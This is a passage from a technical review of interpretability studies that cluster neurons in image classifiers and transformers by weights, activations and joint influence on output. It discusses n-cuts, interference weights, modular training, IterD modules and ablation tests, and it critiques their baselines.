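Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, clearly improved separation. The networks are more separated than chance predicts, but even at the best average in the table, 1.73, about 43 percent of a typical cluster's connection weight links it to neurons in other clusters.

The last row comes from networks that learned random labels for 3,000 images of pure noise. Their clusters were as well separated as those of the clothing classifiers trained without dropout. Noise has no recognizable features for a cluster to specialize in, so a low n-cut can't by itself show that a cluster has a function a person would recognize. When networks failed to learn their random labels, their n-cuts were mostly no better than those of their shuffled versions, so learning, even rote memorization, seems to produce the clusters.

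Filan and colleagues switched to 12 clusters and 50 shuffles per network, and also tested larger models. Small networks trained with dropout or pruning usually had lower n-cuts than their shuffles, often lower than all 50. In mid-sized convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, the researchers treated each channel, the output of one filter, as a neuron. These networks usually did not have lower n-cuts than their shuffles, except with certain combinations of dropout and pruning.

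They also trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one version, the two digits were always the same. In the other, they were unrelated and the network had to report the last digit of their sum, so it would make sense to process each half separately before combining them. As the researchers had predicted, the networks trained on unrelated digits had n-cuts further below those of their shuffled versions, but their n-cuts were no lower in absolute terms than those of the networks trained on matching digits.

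The n-cut has a weakness similar to the silhouette's problem with outliers. Some networks had n-cuts near zero because small groups of neurons had become disconnected from the rest of the network. Filan and colleagues retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero.

The image models most like transformers are ResNets, whose skip connections carry a layer's output past later layers and add it back in. Filan and colleagues tested three ResNets and three other large classifiers, and found each network more clusterable than nearly all of 100 shuffled versions of it. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) handle the skip connections in ResNet18 by counting a unit that feeds several layers as a separate neuron for each layer. Copies of one unit can then end up in different clusters, so the graph partly hides the long-range connections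 that matter most for a comparison with transformers.

### Did the clusters do anything?

Hod and colleagues tested clusters by lesioning them, which means setting all the weights into and out of the chosen neurons to zero. They first split every cluster into single-layer pieces because they reasoned that layers at different depths represent different things. They compared each piece with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

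The table shows their results for clusters built from the weights of the whole network. The Fisher statistic would be about 0.98 if the pieces ranked no differently from random sets, and it rises when unusually many pieces rank near the top for damage. The effect measure runs from 0 to 2, and a value of 1 means that removing the average piece does as much damage as removing a typical random set.

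| Network | Fisher statistic | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18, large photographs | 1.42 | 0.93 |

The method finds some unusually important groups of neurons in every network, but in three of the five networks the average group matters less than a random set of neurons. The random sets also aren't matched to the groups for connection strength, so a group could rank high because its neurons have large weights rather than because they work together.

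The pieces rarely specialized in particular kinds of image. Removing a piece that served mainly to recognize trucks, for example, would hurt accuracy on trucks far more than on other classes. In all five networks, the average piece was less selective by this measure than random sets of neurons. There was better evidence that the neurons in a piece respond to shared visual features. Hod and colleagues generated images to excite all the neurons in a piece at once, and this generally worked better than it did for random sets, although the average advantage was small or absent for weight-based clusters.

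Nobody lesioned a whole multi-layer cluster in these experiments, so the results don't show whether its neurons in different layers jointly cause a behavior. Hod and colleagues also clustered each layer separately, using only its connections to adjacent layers, and found no clear difference in quality between these clusters and those built from the whole network's connections.

### What changes in a transformer

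In a transformer, every neuron has a virtual weight to every neuron in every later layer. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers and 623 million of these weights, five sixths of which connect non-adjacent layers. Llama-3.1-8B has about 102 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and each pair has two virtual weights because the model's neurons are gated.

Neurons in the same layer still have no direct link, so a single-layer cluster still contributes 1 to the n-cut, and the method still favors clusters that cross layers. Giving single-layer clusters a chance would require another kind of edge, such as one based on the similarity of two neurons' read directions. The new problem is that the graph is dense, and most of its links are weak but so numerous that they obscure the strong ones.

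A rough calculation for GPT-2 small shows how much chance alignment can outweigh real links. Each neuron has 33,792 possible partners in the other 11 layers. If we measure links by the absolute cosine between write and read directions, two random directions average about 0.029, which gives the neuron a total edge strength of around 970 from chance alone. If the neuron also belongs to a real group, with 50 partners at a cosine of 0.3, those links add only 15. More than 98 percent of its edge strength would then lead out of the cluster, even if the cluster had exactly the right members.

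Deleting the weak links before clustering works only if the strong links are the ones that matter, and they often aren't.

### Interference weights

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced interference weights, the accidental links between overlapping directions, in toy networks. In their simplest example, a network compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to recover them. Each feature should connect only to itself, so 100 of the 10,000 possible connections are useful. But because the features have to share dimensions, many of the other 9,900 connections also have non-zero values. Activity does flow along these connections, but they either don't help the network do its task or make it perform worse.

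In a second example, closer to the clustering problem, a network has to fit an intended circuit into 16 dimensions. The circuit has 128 features in eight blocks, with no connections between blocks, so clustering the intended connections would separate the blocks without cutting any. In the trained network, however, useful and interference weights overlap in size, so no threshold will remove the interference and leave the circuit intact.

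Olah and colleagues suggest defining interference either by comparing the actual weights with ideal ones or by deleting a weight and seeing whether the network's errors increase. Both methods require a lot of computation in large models. In the simplest example, training a second network from a different random start also helped identify interference, because the useful weights were large in both networks while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Olah and colleagues describe all of these results as very preliminary.

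*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) follows this up in a real, if very small, transformer. It has one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced its neurons with learned features and wrote out every direct connection among tokens, positions, features and output scores, which came to about 331 million virtual weights. They measured two properties of these weights:

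- **Effectiveness** is how much a weight changes the model's predictions. It estimates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight, averaged over text.
- **Helpfulness** is how much the model's prediction error rises, on average, when the researchers remove the weight. It is negative if the model does better without the weight.

A large weight can do almost nothing if the token it affects is very unlikely. For a weight that affects the score of just one token, effectiveness on a given text is ½ × a² × p × (1 − p), where a is the amount the weight adds to the score and p is the token's probability. If a weight adds 1 to the score of a token with probability 0.5, its effectiveness is 0.125. If it adds 5 to the score of a token with a probability of one in a million, its effectiveness is 0.0000125, which is ten thousand times lower.

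The tiny model has a weight of this kind. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", and whenever it changes the predictions, it makes them worse. Sorting by effectiveness instead brings up sensible continuations, such as "E", which the model needs to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE".

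The largest weights are sometimes helpful, as they were for a feature for Chinese text. Overall, though, removing the least effective weights first did far less damage than removing the smallest first. Removing the least effective 70 percent increased prediction error by 0.01 nats (the natural-log units also used for KL divergence), and removing 85 percent increased it by 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, whereas helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range.

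If these results carry over to links between neurons, effectiveness would be a better measure of edge strength than the absolute weight. But a one-layer model has no links between neurons in different layers, so studying it can't show how many of those links are interference. Using effectiveness also wouldn't make the graph sparse. About 48 percent of a random sample of weights had positive average helpfulness, and keeping 30 percent of the virtual weights still leaves roughly 100 million, over thirty times the model's original parameter count. Helpfulness is more concentrated than those numbers suggest, however, since the researchers estimate that 2.4 percent of the weights account for 90 percent of the total.

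### Strong links in the communication map

Wang's communication map scores each pair of neurons by the absolute cosine between one neuron's write direction and the other's read direction, after folding the fixed part of the normalisation into the read directions. If the directions are random, the distribution of this score is known exactly, so one can calculate how many links should pass any threshold by chance. The last column below gives the average number of links per neuron across GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons.

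| Minimum absolute cosine | Links expected by chance | Links found | Average links per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 | 27.8 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 | 7.6 |
| 0.30 | 0.00000001 | 26,100 | 1.4 |
| 0.50 | Practically none | 2,066 | 0.1 |

The clusters depend heavily on the threshold for counting a link. At 0.5, the threshold Wang uses to define a "wire", at least 89 percent of the neurons have no links and can't belong to any cluster. At 0.2, a typical neuron has several partners, and random directions produce almost no false links. Wires also exist in larger models, such as Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,837 among 133 billion pairs.

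Beating chance here means only that the alignment is stronger than random directions would produce. Interference weights can also beat chance, because training doesn't arrange features randomly. The correlated activity of wired neurons is suggestive but could have another cause. If a neuron writes in nearly the same direction that it reads, a later neuron that reads this direction will fire on the same tokens whether or not the first neuron's output makes any difference. Wang describes the map as one of potential connections for this reason.

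Wang clustered only the attention heads and used a stricter rule to connect them. The rule compares each pair of heads only with pairs that have the same connection type and are the same number of layers apart. A pair gets an edge if its weights align unusually well for that group, with a correction that keeps the expected share of false edges below 5 percent. Of 28,512 candidates, 1,051 became edges.

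The modest preference for longer distances among linked heads depends on this rule. About 6 percent of pairs one to five layers apart are linked, compared with 11 to 14 percent of those seven or more layers apart. But the rule sets a separate standard for every distance, so the result means that distant pairs are more often exceptional for their distance. It doesn't mean that distant links are stronger. When Wang instead compares all pairs with random directions, above-chance links are concentrated where heads in layers 2 to 6 write to heads one to three layers later. Whether communication looks local or long-range depends on the baseline. (There are long-range links by either standard. Heads in layer 0, for example, are strongly aligned with heads in layers 10 and 11.)

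The five communities are not sharply separated. Their modularity is 0.283, which is the share of link weight inside communities minus the share expected if heads kept their number of links but connected at random. A random graph with as many nodes and links would typically score about the same, because an algorithm that searches for the best division will find some modularity in any graph. Better evidence that the communities are real comes from ten runs of the algorithm from different starting points, which gave similar divisions (an average adjusted Rand index of 0.84 against the first), and from removing one community, which destroyed nearly all of the model's copying ability.

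That ablation result is clear in GPT-2 medium, where removing a community of 47 heads reduced copying by 93.4 percent, compared with 2 percent for random sets matched by layer. It is harder to interpret in some other models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads, so the layer-matched sets had to reuse half of the community's heads. Removing those sets reduced copying by 90.5 percent, compared with 97.1 percent for the community. In GPT-Neo, removing random sets was also nearly as damaging as removing the community.

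Wang also ran one experiment on neurons, using the five induction heads in GPT-2 small, which do much of the copying. Wang ranked all earlier neurons by how closely their write directions match what those heads read. Replacing the activations of the top 1,000 neurons with their averages reduced copying by 19.5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Replacing only the top 100 reduced copying by 0.6 percent. In Pythia-160m, replacing the top 1,000 reduced copying by 37.1 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for random sets, but it also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

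This is causal evidence that weights alone can identify a group of neurons with a common role. The group spans several layers, but unevenly. Of the 200 neurons most closely aligned with each induction head, between 76 and 142 are in layer 4. An even spread over the earlier layers would put 29 to 40 there. The experiment didn't test the layers separately, so we don't know whether the neurons outside layer 4 are needed.

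### Training a network to have separate clusters

If ordinary training leaves clusters strongly connected to each other, one option is to train the network to separate them. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary et al., 2025) measures this separation with a score called clusterability. The paper assigns each input and output of a weight matrix to one of k clusters. Clusterability is the sum of the squared weights that connect inputs and outputs in the same cluster, divided by the sum of all the squared weights. Completely separate clusters score 1, and random clusters of equal size score 1/k.

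For an image classifier trained in the usual way, the best score found with two clusters was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random clusters. More clusters gave lower scores, and Pythia-70m, a small language model, gave similar results. Squaring the weights makes the clusters look more separate than they are. In the chain example, the chains contain 90 percent of the absolute weight but 98.8 percent of the squared weight.

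Golechha and colleagues then added a reward for clusterability to the training objective. They divided each matrix into equal consecutive blocks, because starting from clusters found by an algorithm brought no lasting benefit, and trained the network to use connections within the blocks. A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition reached complete separation between blocks and still solved the task perfectly. In an image classifier, the ordinary network's circuits for individual classes had on average 61 percent more parameters than those of the network trained for clusterability. Because the training produced these clusters, they don't show how an ordinary model is organized.

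The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text with four clusters. They switched on one cluster at a time and counted how many of the four failed to make the right prediction alone. All four failed on about 30 percent of examples in the ordinary model, but on only about 1 percent in the modular one. In the February 2025 version of the paper, the researchers take this as a sign that predictions need fewer clusters and that the clusters specialize. But the count doesn't support specialization, because if only one cluster fails on an example, the other three can each handle it alone, which suggests that they duplicate each other's work.

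The clusters also contain different elements from Filan and colleagues' clusters. In a plain layered network, a weight matrix connects two layers of neurons, so a cluster in one matrix includes neurons from both. In a transformer, an MLP's input matrix connects the residual stream to a single layer of neurons, and its output matrix connects those neurons back to the stream. A cluster in either matrix therefore contains neurons from only one layer, along with some of the stream's dimensions. Clusters in different layers could still form a larger cluster if they read and wrote the same part of the stream, but the clusterability score is computed separately for each matrix and doesn't measure this.

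## Clusters built from activations

Connection weights show which neurons could influence each other, while activations show which neurons a model uses on the same text, whether or not they are directly connected. To cluster neurons by activation, researchers run the model on many texts, record every neuron's activations, and group neurons with similar records. The clusters depend on the choice of texts and on how the researchers reduce thousands of activations per neuron to one measure of similarity.

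### Grouping neurons one layer at a time

The early studies that clustered transformer neurons by their activations never grouped neurons from different layers. One of them, MoEfication (2021), divides each MLP layer of an ordinary trained model into blocks of neurons, called experts. To save computation, the model then runs only some of the blocks on each token, as a mixture-of-experts model does. Neurons that tend to fire together go in the same block, so that the model can skip the other blocks. The model chooses experts separately at each layer, so an expert that spanned several layers would be no use for this purpose.

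In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues used MoEfication to test whether neurons with the same function sit in the same expert. They divided each encoder layer of Google's text-to-text model T5 into 16 experts. They used 576 yes-or-no problems, of which 529 were about which of two senses a word had, 39 were about whether a stated fact was correct, and eight came from standard language tasks such as judging sentiment. For each problem, they picked the 1 percent of neurons in each layer whose activations best predicted the answer. They called an expert "functional" if it held significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance (p < 0.001).

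| Kind of problem | Functional experts | Functional groups in a random division |
|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 33.8% | 25.2% |
| Facts | 21.4% | 6.1% |
| Language tasks | 12.0% | 0.7% |

A quarter of the random groups passed the word-sense test, though only about one in a thousand should have. The test assumes that the problems are independent, but the same neuron can be among the best predictors for many of them, and a group that contains a few such neurons will pass. Without the random groups for comparison, the clusters' pass rate of 33.8 percent would have looked like strong evidence. The results for facts and language tasks are more convincing.

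Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to the experts that best predicted the language tasks. Disrupting 10 percent of the experts in the last four layers, about 3 percent of all experts in the model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30 percent, to about the level of random guessing. Above 6 percent, disrupting whole experts did more damage than disrupting the same number of individually chosen neurons, which suggests that neurons in an expert depend on each other. The results were much weaker for Switch Transformer, a model with built-in experts. When the researchers disabled its functional experts in the last four layers and then fine-tuned it, its average score fell only from 73.2 to 72.8.

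*Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (2023) grouped neurons by their input weights instead, and found that the groups matched clear clusters of activity. Some groups were active on only a few of eight language tasks, and others on nearly all.

None of this work can show whether functional clusters span layers. If twenty neurons in layer 3 and twenty in layer 9 handled the same function, both methods would treat them as two separate experts. The noise experiment disrupted neurons in four layers at once, but the researchers chose those layers because they contained the neurons that best predicted the language tasks.

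### Pooling neurons from every layer

Yu and colleagues dropped the restriction to single layers. They pooled all the MLP neurons of three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the largest of which has about 530,000 such neurons. They used 1,200 prompts from each of seven categories (coding, math, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing), keeping only prompts that clearly belonged to one category. They used 7,000 of these prompts to find the clusters and the other 1,400 for testing.

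For each neuron and prompt, they averaged the absolute value of the activation over all tokens. They then standardised each neuron's averages across prompts, so a score of 1 means the neuron's average for that prompt was one standard deviation above its mean.

The method divides neurons and prompts at the same time. Each of its K modules consists of a set of neurons and a set of prompts, and every neuron and every prompt belongs to exactly one module. A good division maximizes the product of two quantities:

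- **Activation modularity** is the average score over all neuron–prompt pairs in which both belong to the same module. It is high if each module's neurons are unusually active on that module's prompts.
- **The balance score** is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of prompts. The harmonic mean is low if even one module is small.

Yu and colleagues added the balance score because maximizing activation modularity alone can produce one huge module and many tiny ones. The algorithm, called IterD, works as follows:

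1. Start from a rough division, such as one from k-means.
2. Keep the prompts fixed. Go through the neurons one by one and move each to the module that gives the highest product.
3. Keep the neurons fixed and do the same for the prompts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing moves.

No single move can lower the product, but the procedure can get stuck at a division that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall, so the result may depend on the starting point. The clustering is layer-blind because neither the score nor the algorithm uses the neurons' layers.

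The researchers compared IterD with five standard methods. The next table gives the results for the 7B model with ten modules. For the last column, they averaged each module's activity on each prompt and trained a logistic regression classifier to predict the prompt's category from those ten averages. Random guessing would have an accuracy of one in seven, or 0.143.

| Method | Activation modularity | Balance score (millions) | Product (millions) | Accuracy |
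|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.639 | 20.6 | 13.1 | 0.707 |
| Mini-batch k-means | 0.624 | 20.1 | 12.5 | 0.734 |
| Agglomerative | 0.518 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 0.730 |
| Spectral | 0.384 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.614 |
| Spectral co-clustering | 0.522 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 0.649 |
| IterD | 0.702 | 35.9 | 25.2 | 0.754 |

IterD has the highest product, which is expected because no other method is designed to maximize it. Most of its lead over k-means comes from balance, which is 74 percent higher, while activation modularity is only 10 percent higher. The product is a poor guide to how informative the modules are, since spectral co-clustering has the second-highest product but the second-lowest accuracy.

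The accuracy comparison is fairer, because no method used the category labels to form its clusters. IterD classified 65 more of the 1,400 test prompts correctly than k-means did, and 28 more than mini-batch k-means, the best of the alternatives. With 15 modules, its accuracy rose to 0.824, against 0.791 for the best alternative. The gains are modest but fairly consistent. However, the comparison did not include simple controls such as a random division of the neurons and a division by layer. If the average activity of each layer predicted the category just as well, there would be little reason to prefer modules that cross layers.

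The co-activation itself is certainly real. By a rough calculation, if we shuffled the prompts separately for each neuron, even the best division would have an activation modularity below 0.15, whereas IterD achieved 0.702.

Yu and colleagues describe the modules as "decoupled", partly because a heatmap shows that each module's neurons have high activity on that module's prompts and low activity on the other modules' prompts. Some of this contrast comes from the standardisation, which makes each neuron's scores average zero over all the prompts. A neuron that scores well above zero on its own module's prompts must therefore average below zero on the rest.

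### How balance shapes the modules

The balance score strongly favors modules of equal size, and the modules came out nearly equal. Ten exactly equal modules in the 7B model would score about 37.1 million, and IterD reached 35.9 million. There is no obvious reason for a language model to use the same number of neurons for role-playing as for math.

A small example shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose that 90 neurons are active on 90 texts and silent on ten others, while another ten neurons are active only on those ten texts. Here are two ways to make two modules:

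- **The correct division** has modules of 90 × 90 = 8,100 and 10 × 10 = 100 pairs. Its activation modularity is 0.37 and its balance score is 198, so the product is 72.
- **An equal division** puts 50 of the 90 neurons and 50 of their texts in one module, and everything else in the other. Its activation modularity is only 0.07, but its balance score is 2,500, so the product is 167.

The equal division scores better on the objective, even though it splits the large group in two and puts the small group in a module with other neurons. A function that uses a small share of the neurons on a small share of the prompts is therefore unlikely to get its own module.

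Putting each neuron in exactly one module causes a related problem. Yu and colleagues call this a simplification meant to capture each neuron's main function. But a neuron in layer 25 that helps with both retrieval and math, and is more active on math, counts only toward math. Retrieval then appears to use fewer deep neurons than it does.

### Where the modules sit

Dividing the 36-layer 3B model into ten modules instead of five gives a more detailed picture than the contrast between retrieval in shallow layers and math and code in deeper ones.

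| Module | Where its neurons are concentrated |
|---|---|
| Information retrieval and direct queries | Sharp peak at layers 1 and 2 |
| Math and physics | Peaks at layers 15 and 32 |
| Algorithmic programming | Peak at layer 23 |
| Role-playing | Peak at layer 26 |
| Writing | Broad, across the middle layers |
| Translation and linguistics | Fairly even |
| Non-English text | Early and late layers, few in the middle |

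These distributions have no chance baseline either, but we can estimate one roughly. Each layer of the 3B model has 11,008 neurons. A random module with a tenth of all the model's neurons would have about 1,100 from each layer, rarely differing from that by more than 100. A peak that stands out clearly in a bar chart is therefore almost certainly not due to chance.

The concentration could still come from similar inputs rather than shared function. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) compared whole layers and found that the correlation between their feature vectors falls with distance, though more slowly in the middle of the network. Neurons in neighboring layers therefore receive similar inputs, so clustering by activation will tend to group them even if they do different things with those inputs.

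The non-English module has some independent support. *LASA* found that Llama's vectors for whole queries clustered by language in early and late layers and by meaning in the middle layers. Two methods, each used on a different model, thus point to the same layers for language-specific processing.

The conclusion that retrieval needs only the lower layers is much weaker, because a count of neurons doesn't show which ones a task depends on, and the researchers never switched off a module to test this. The modules' names also make them sound more like skills than the evidence supports. A language model generated each name from the prompts that activated the module most. In an example with five modules, it described one as "short, direct queries" and another as text in languages other than English. These names describe prompts, and neurons could respond to those prompts for trivial reasons.

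Averaging activations over tokens makes clusters more likely to reflect prompt length and broad topics. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the first token of every prompt and zero on all the others. Its average is 1 on a ten-token prompt and 0.1 on a hundred-token prompt. The method would group it with neurons that respond to short queries, although it responds the same way to both prompts. Averaging also favors broad topics. A neuron that fires on digits and one that fires on the word "therefore" might never fire on the same token, but both will have high averages on math prompts.

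Averaging, however, can capture related neurons that activate on different tokens. An early neuron may activate on the third token of a sentence, and attention may carry the result to a late neuron on the tenth. A token-by-token comparison would miss that pair.

### Functional networks from brain imaging

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, used independent component analysis, a method that neuroscientists apply to brain scans. It assumes that every measured signal is a weighted sum of a few hidden sources that vary independently of each other. The signals in this study come from a model's MLPs, token after token, rather than from points in the brain over time.

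The algorithm assumes X = AS, where X contains the measured signals, S the sources and A the weights, and estimates A and S from X alone. Each source has a weight for every unit in the model, and the units with weights above a threshold form a "functional network". Unlike Yu and colleagues' modules, these networks can overlap, so the method can accommodate a unit with several roles.

However, Liu and colleagues used as units the components of each MLP layer's output, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 9,216 of these units, 768 for each layer. They are not neurons in the usual sense, because every neuron in a layer contributes to each of that layer's outputs. The networks therefore show which dimensions of the residual stream the MLPs write to at the same time.

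Liu and colleagues extracted ten template networks from texts of four kinds (news, encyclopedia articles, math and code), then looked for the same networks in individual texts. They counted two networks as the same if the units they shared made up more than 20 percent of the units in the two networks combined. Under this loose standard, two networks of 50 units each would need to share only 17. Over the ten templates and four kinds of text, they found 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks are too few to capture them. The counts would also fall if larger models had less stable networks.

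The analysis pools all layers, so a network can span several of them. Most of the networks' units are in the deeper layers, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that functional connections are stronger there. But they did not compare this result with chance, and the weights in A keep the original scale of the signals. If MLP outputs vary more in deeper layers, more of them will pass the threshold regardless of their functional connections.

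*FNF* (2026) uses functional networks to identify where a model came from. When given the same input, models with the same training lineage showed consistent activation patterns in corresponding networks, while unrelated models did not. This suggests that the networks reflect a lasting property of a model, but it doesn't indicate how many layers they span.

Liu and colleagues ran the causal test missing from the work on Qwen modules. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news articles into topics, then masked the units in each network.

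| Units masked in GPT-2 | Accuracy on news topics |
|---|---|
| None | 0.861 |
| Network 5 (36 units) | 0.575 |
| Network 2 (21 units) | 0.664 |
| Network 9 (15 units) | 0.675 |
| Network 7 (15 units) | 0.848 |
| All ten networks (under 2 percent of units) | 0.556 |
| Random 15 percent of units | 0.849 |

Masking did serious damage for four of the ten networks and made little difference for the other six. Networks 7 and 9 have the same number of units, so size alone doesn't explain which networks matter.

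The random set, though much larger, is a weak control because it isn't matched for layers or for the size of the outputs. In many transformers, a few dimensions of the residual stream carry unusually large values, and masking them can disrupt the whole model. If the analysis picks out those dimensions, the networks would look crucial even if they had no particular function.

The results from the larger models provide some evidence for this. Masking all ten networks reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the news articles from 0.719 to zero. A model that had only lost its ability to recognize topics would still get some answers right by chance, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. Masking one network in ChatGLM made the model repeat a number over and over when asked for a summary.

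Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, masking every unit outside the networks. GPT-2 reached an accuracy of 0.860 with 1,281 of its 9,216 units, almost the same as the full model's. With only 86 units it reached 0.685, although much of that may come from attention, which the researchers left intact.

These experiments show that some small sets of units matter a great deal, but not that the sets need to cross layers. The researchers masked each set as a whole, so the table would look the same if all the damage came from the units in one layer.

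### Firing together without working together

Neurons can fire together because they respond to the same property of the text. Suppose neuron A in layer 5 and neuron B in layer 20 both respond to every French text, so their activations are almost perfectly correlated. B may get its information about French from other neurons and not use A's output at all. Switching A off would then leave B's activations unchanged. The two neurons would still belong to the same activation cluster, which would span two layers even though A has no effect on B.

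The correlation can be substantial even if the shared topic only partly drives each neuron. Yu and colleagues' data has seven equally common topics. If two neurons in such data are on average 2 units more active on math than on the other topics, and otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their correlation over all the texts is 0.33, although it is zero within any one topic. Choosing only prompts that clearly belong to one category makes the topics more distinct than in ordinary text, which probably strengthens such correlations.

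One remedy is to measure correlations within a topic or within a single text. Differences in topic between texts can't produce correlations within one text. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured correlations within single texts, using a method they call graph probing. For each text, they computed the correlation between every pair of hidden-state dimensions in a layer across the text's tokens. They then trained a second network to predict from these correlations how well the model would predict the text. When they averaged the correlations by academic subject in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the patterns for any two subjects had a correlation above 0.9. Most dimensions that activate together within a layer of that model seem to do so whatever the subject.

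Graph probing provides no evidence about links between layers, since each graph contains only one layer. Its nodes are dimensions of the hidden state rather than MLP neurons, and Zheng and colleagues had not yet looked for modules in the graphs. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* reports modular communities in Gemma 3, but it also builds a separate network for each layer, from learned features. Measuring the within-text correlations between neurons in different layers would help check modules like those of Yu and colleagues.

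Restricting the analysis to a single text would not settle whether neurons that activate together form a functional cluster, because many shared causes of activation would remain. For example, two neurons may both respond to digits or to the start of a sentence.

The opposite error is also possible. If an early neuron's function is to suppress a late one, the two will rarely be active together, so a method that looks for joint activity will put them in different clusters, even though they work together more directly than A and B do in the French example.

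To find out whether a cluster's layers work together, researchers need to intervene. They could switch off the cluster's neurons in the lower layers, check whether its neurons in the upper layers change, and compare the result with switching off random neurons from the same lower layers. In the French example, B would stay the same. If the cluster carries out a multi-layer computation, its upper neurons should change more than they do when the random neurons are switched off. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured only how their interventions affected the model's answers. Disabling two unconnected neurons can harm those answers as much as disabling two connected ones.

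## Clusters built from joint influence on the output

Neurons can fire together without affecting what the model predicts. Another way to build clusters is to estimate which neurons influence each prediction, then group those that repeatedly influence the same predictions.

In 2022, Helm-Burger adapted causal tracing to individual neurons instead of whole layers in GPT2-xl, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, and described the work in *Progress Report 2*, a short LessWrong post. Causal tracing corrupts the input, then restores part of the model's original activity to see how much of the right answer comes back. Looking through a couple of hundred plots by eye, Helm-Burger saw two patterns, which sometimes occurred together. One was a narrow band of neurons running through many layers (a "vertical group"), and the other was heavy involvement within one layer (a "horizontal group"). Helm-Burger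 wasn't confident that the code was correct. A follow-up ran a community-detection algorithm on the traced neurons, but only within layers, so its clusters could not capture the vertical groups.

Four years later, Shilov and colleagues ran a much larger search that ignored which layer each neuron was in. They tested thousands of neuron groups in Llama-3.1-8B by intervening on the model, in work published in November 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire.

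### How the search works

Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and a quarter each from Wikipedia and mathematical web pages. They added about half a million prompts from smaller sources, such as computer code, quiz questions and text in other European languages. The search has five steps:

1. At the last token of each prompt, score every neuron by |h × ∂ log p/∂h|, where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the token that the model considers most likely to come next.
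2. List the five highest-scoring neurons in each of layers 0 to 29, which makes 150 neurons per prompt.
3. For every pair of neurons, count the prompts that list both. Link the pair if this count is at least five and is far above what chance predicts.
4. Divide the resulting graph into communities with the Leiden algorithm, at six levels of detail.
5. Remove 17 "always on" neurons, which appear in the lists for more than 20 percent of prompts, and keep communities of up to 128 neurons.

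The score in step 1 estimates how much log p would change if the neuron's activation were set to zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3 scores 0.6. Because the score is an absolute value, a neuron with the same activation and a gradient of +0.3 also scores 0.6. A community can therefore contain neurons that push the prediction in opposite directions.

Step 3 computes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the count expected by chance. Shilov and colleagues link a pair only if its z-score is at least 8. If 1,000 joint appearances are expected by chance, the standard deviation is about 32, so the pair needs roughly 1,250 to be linked. The z-score is also the strength of the link.

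The Leiden algorithm looks for the division into communities with the highest total score. Each community's score is the sum of the link strengths between its members, minus a fixed penalty γ for every pair of members. Suppose the link strengths are 300 between A and B, 300 between B and C, and 100 between A and C. With γ = 128, keeping all three together scores 700 − 3 × 128 = 316, which is higher than any split. With γ = 256, the three together score −68, while grouping A with B and leaving C on its own scores 44, as does grouping B with C and leaving A on its own. Higher values of γ give smaller, more tightly linked communities. Shilov and colleagues used values from 32 to 1,024, doubling each time, and pooled the results.

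Neither the links nor the algorithm uses the distance between layers. The only rule about layers is the quota of five neurons from each.

### Three tests with ablation

A community found this way is only a candidate. Shilov and colleagues tested the candidates on another ten million prompts, setting neurons to zero at the last token and measuring the KL divergence from the intact model's prediction. A community has to pass three tests on the same prompt:

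| Test | Neurons set to zero | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community's neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All other MLP neurons in the same layers, except the always-on ones | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones | At least 0.7 |

If the intact model is certain of the next token, a divergence at the 0.7 threshold means that the altered model gives this token a probability of about 50 percent. At the 0.2 threshold, the probability is about 82 percent.

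Layer necessity guards against trivial successes. On many prompts, a given layer's MLP contributes little to the prediction, so deleting nearly all of its neurons has little effect, and any handful of remaining neurons would look sufficient.

A community can pass in just some of its layers. The researchers listed each community's layers in order and tried every unbroken stretch of that list, so a community in six layers has 21 chances to pass on each prompt and one in twelve layers has 78. This raises the pass rate, particularly for communities with many layers.

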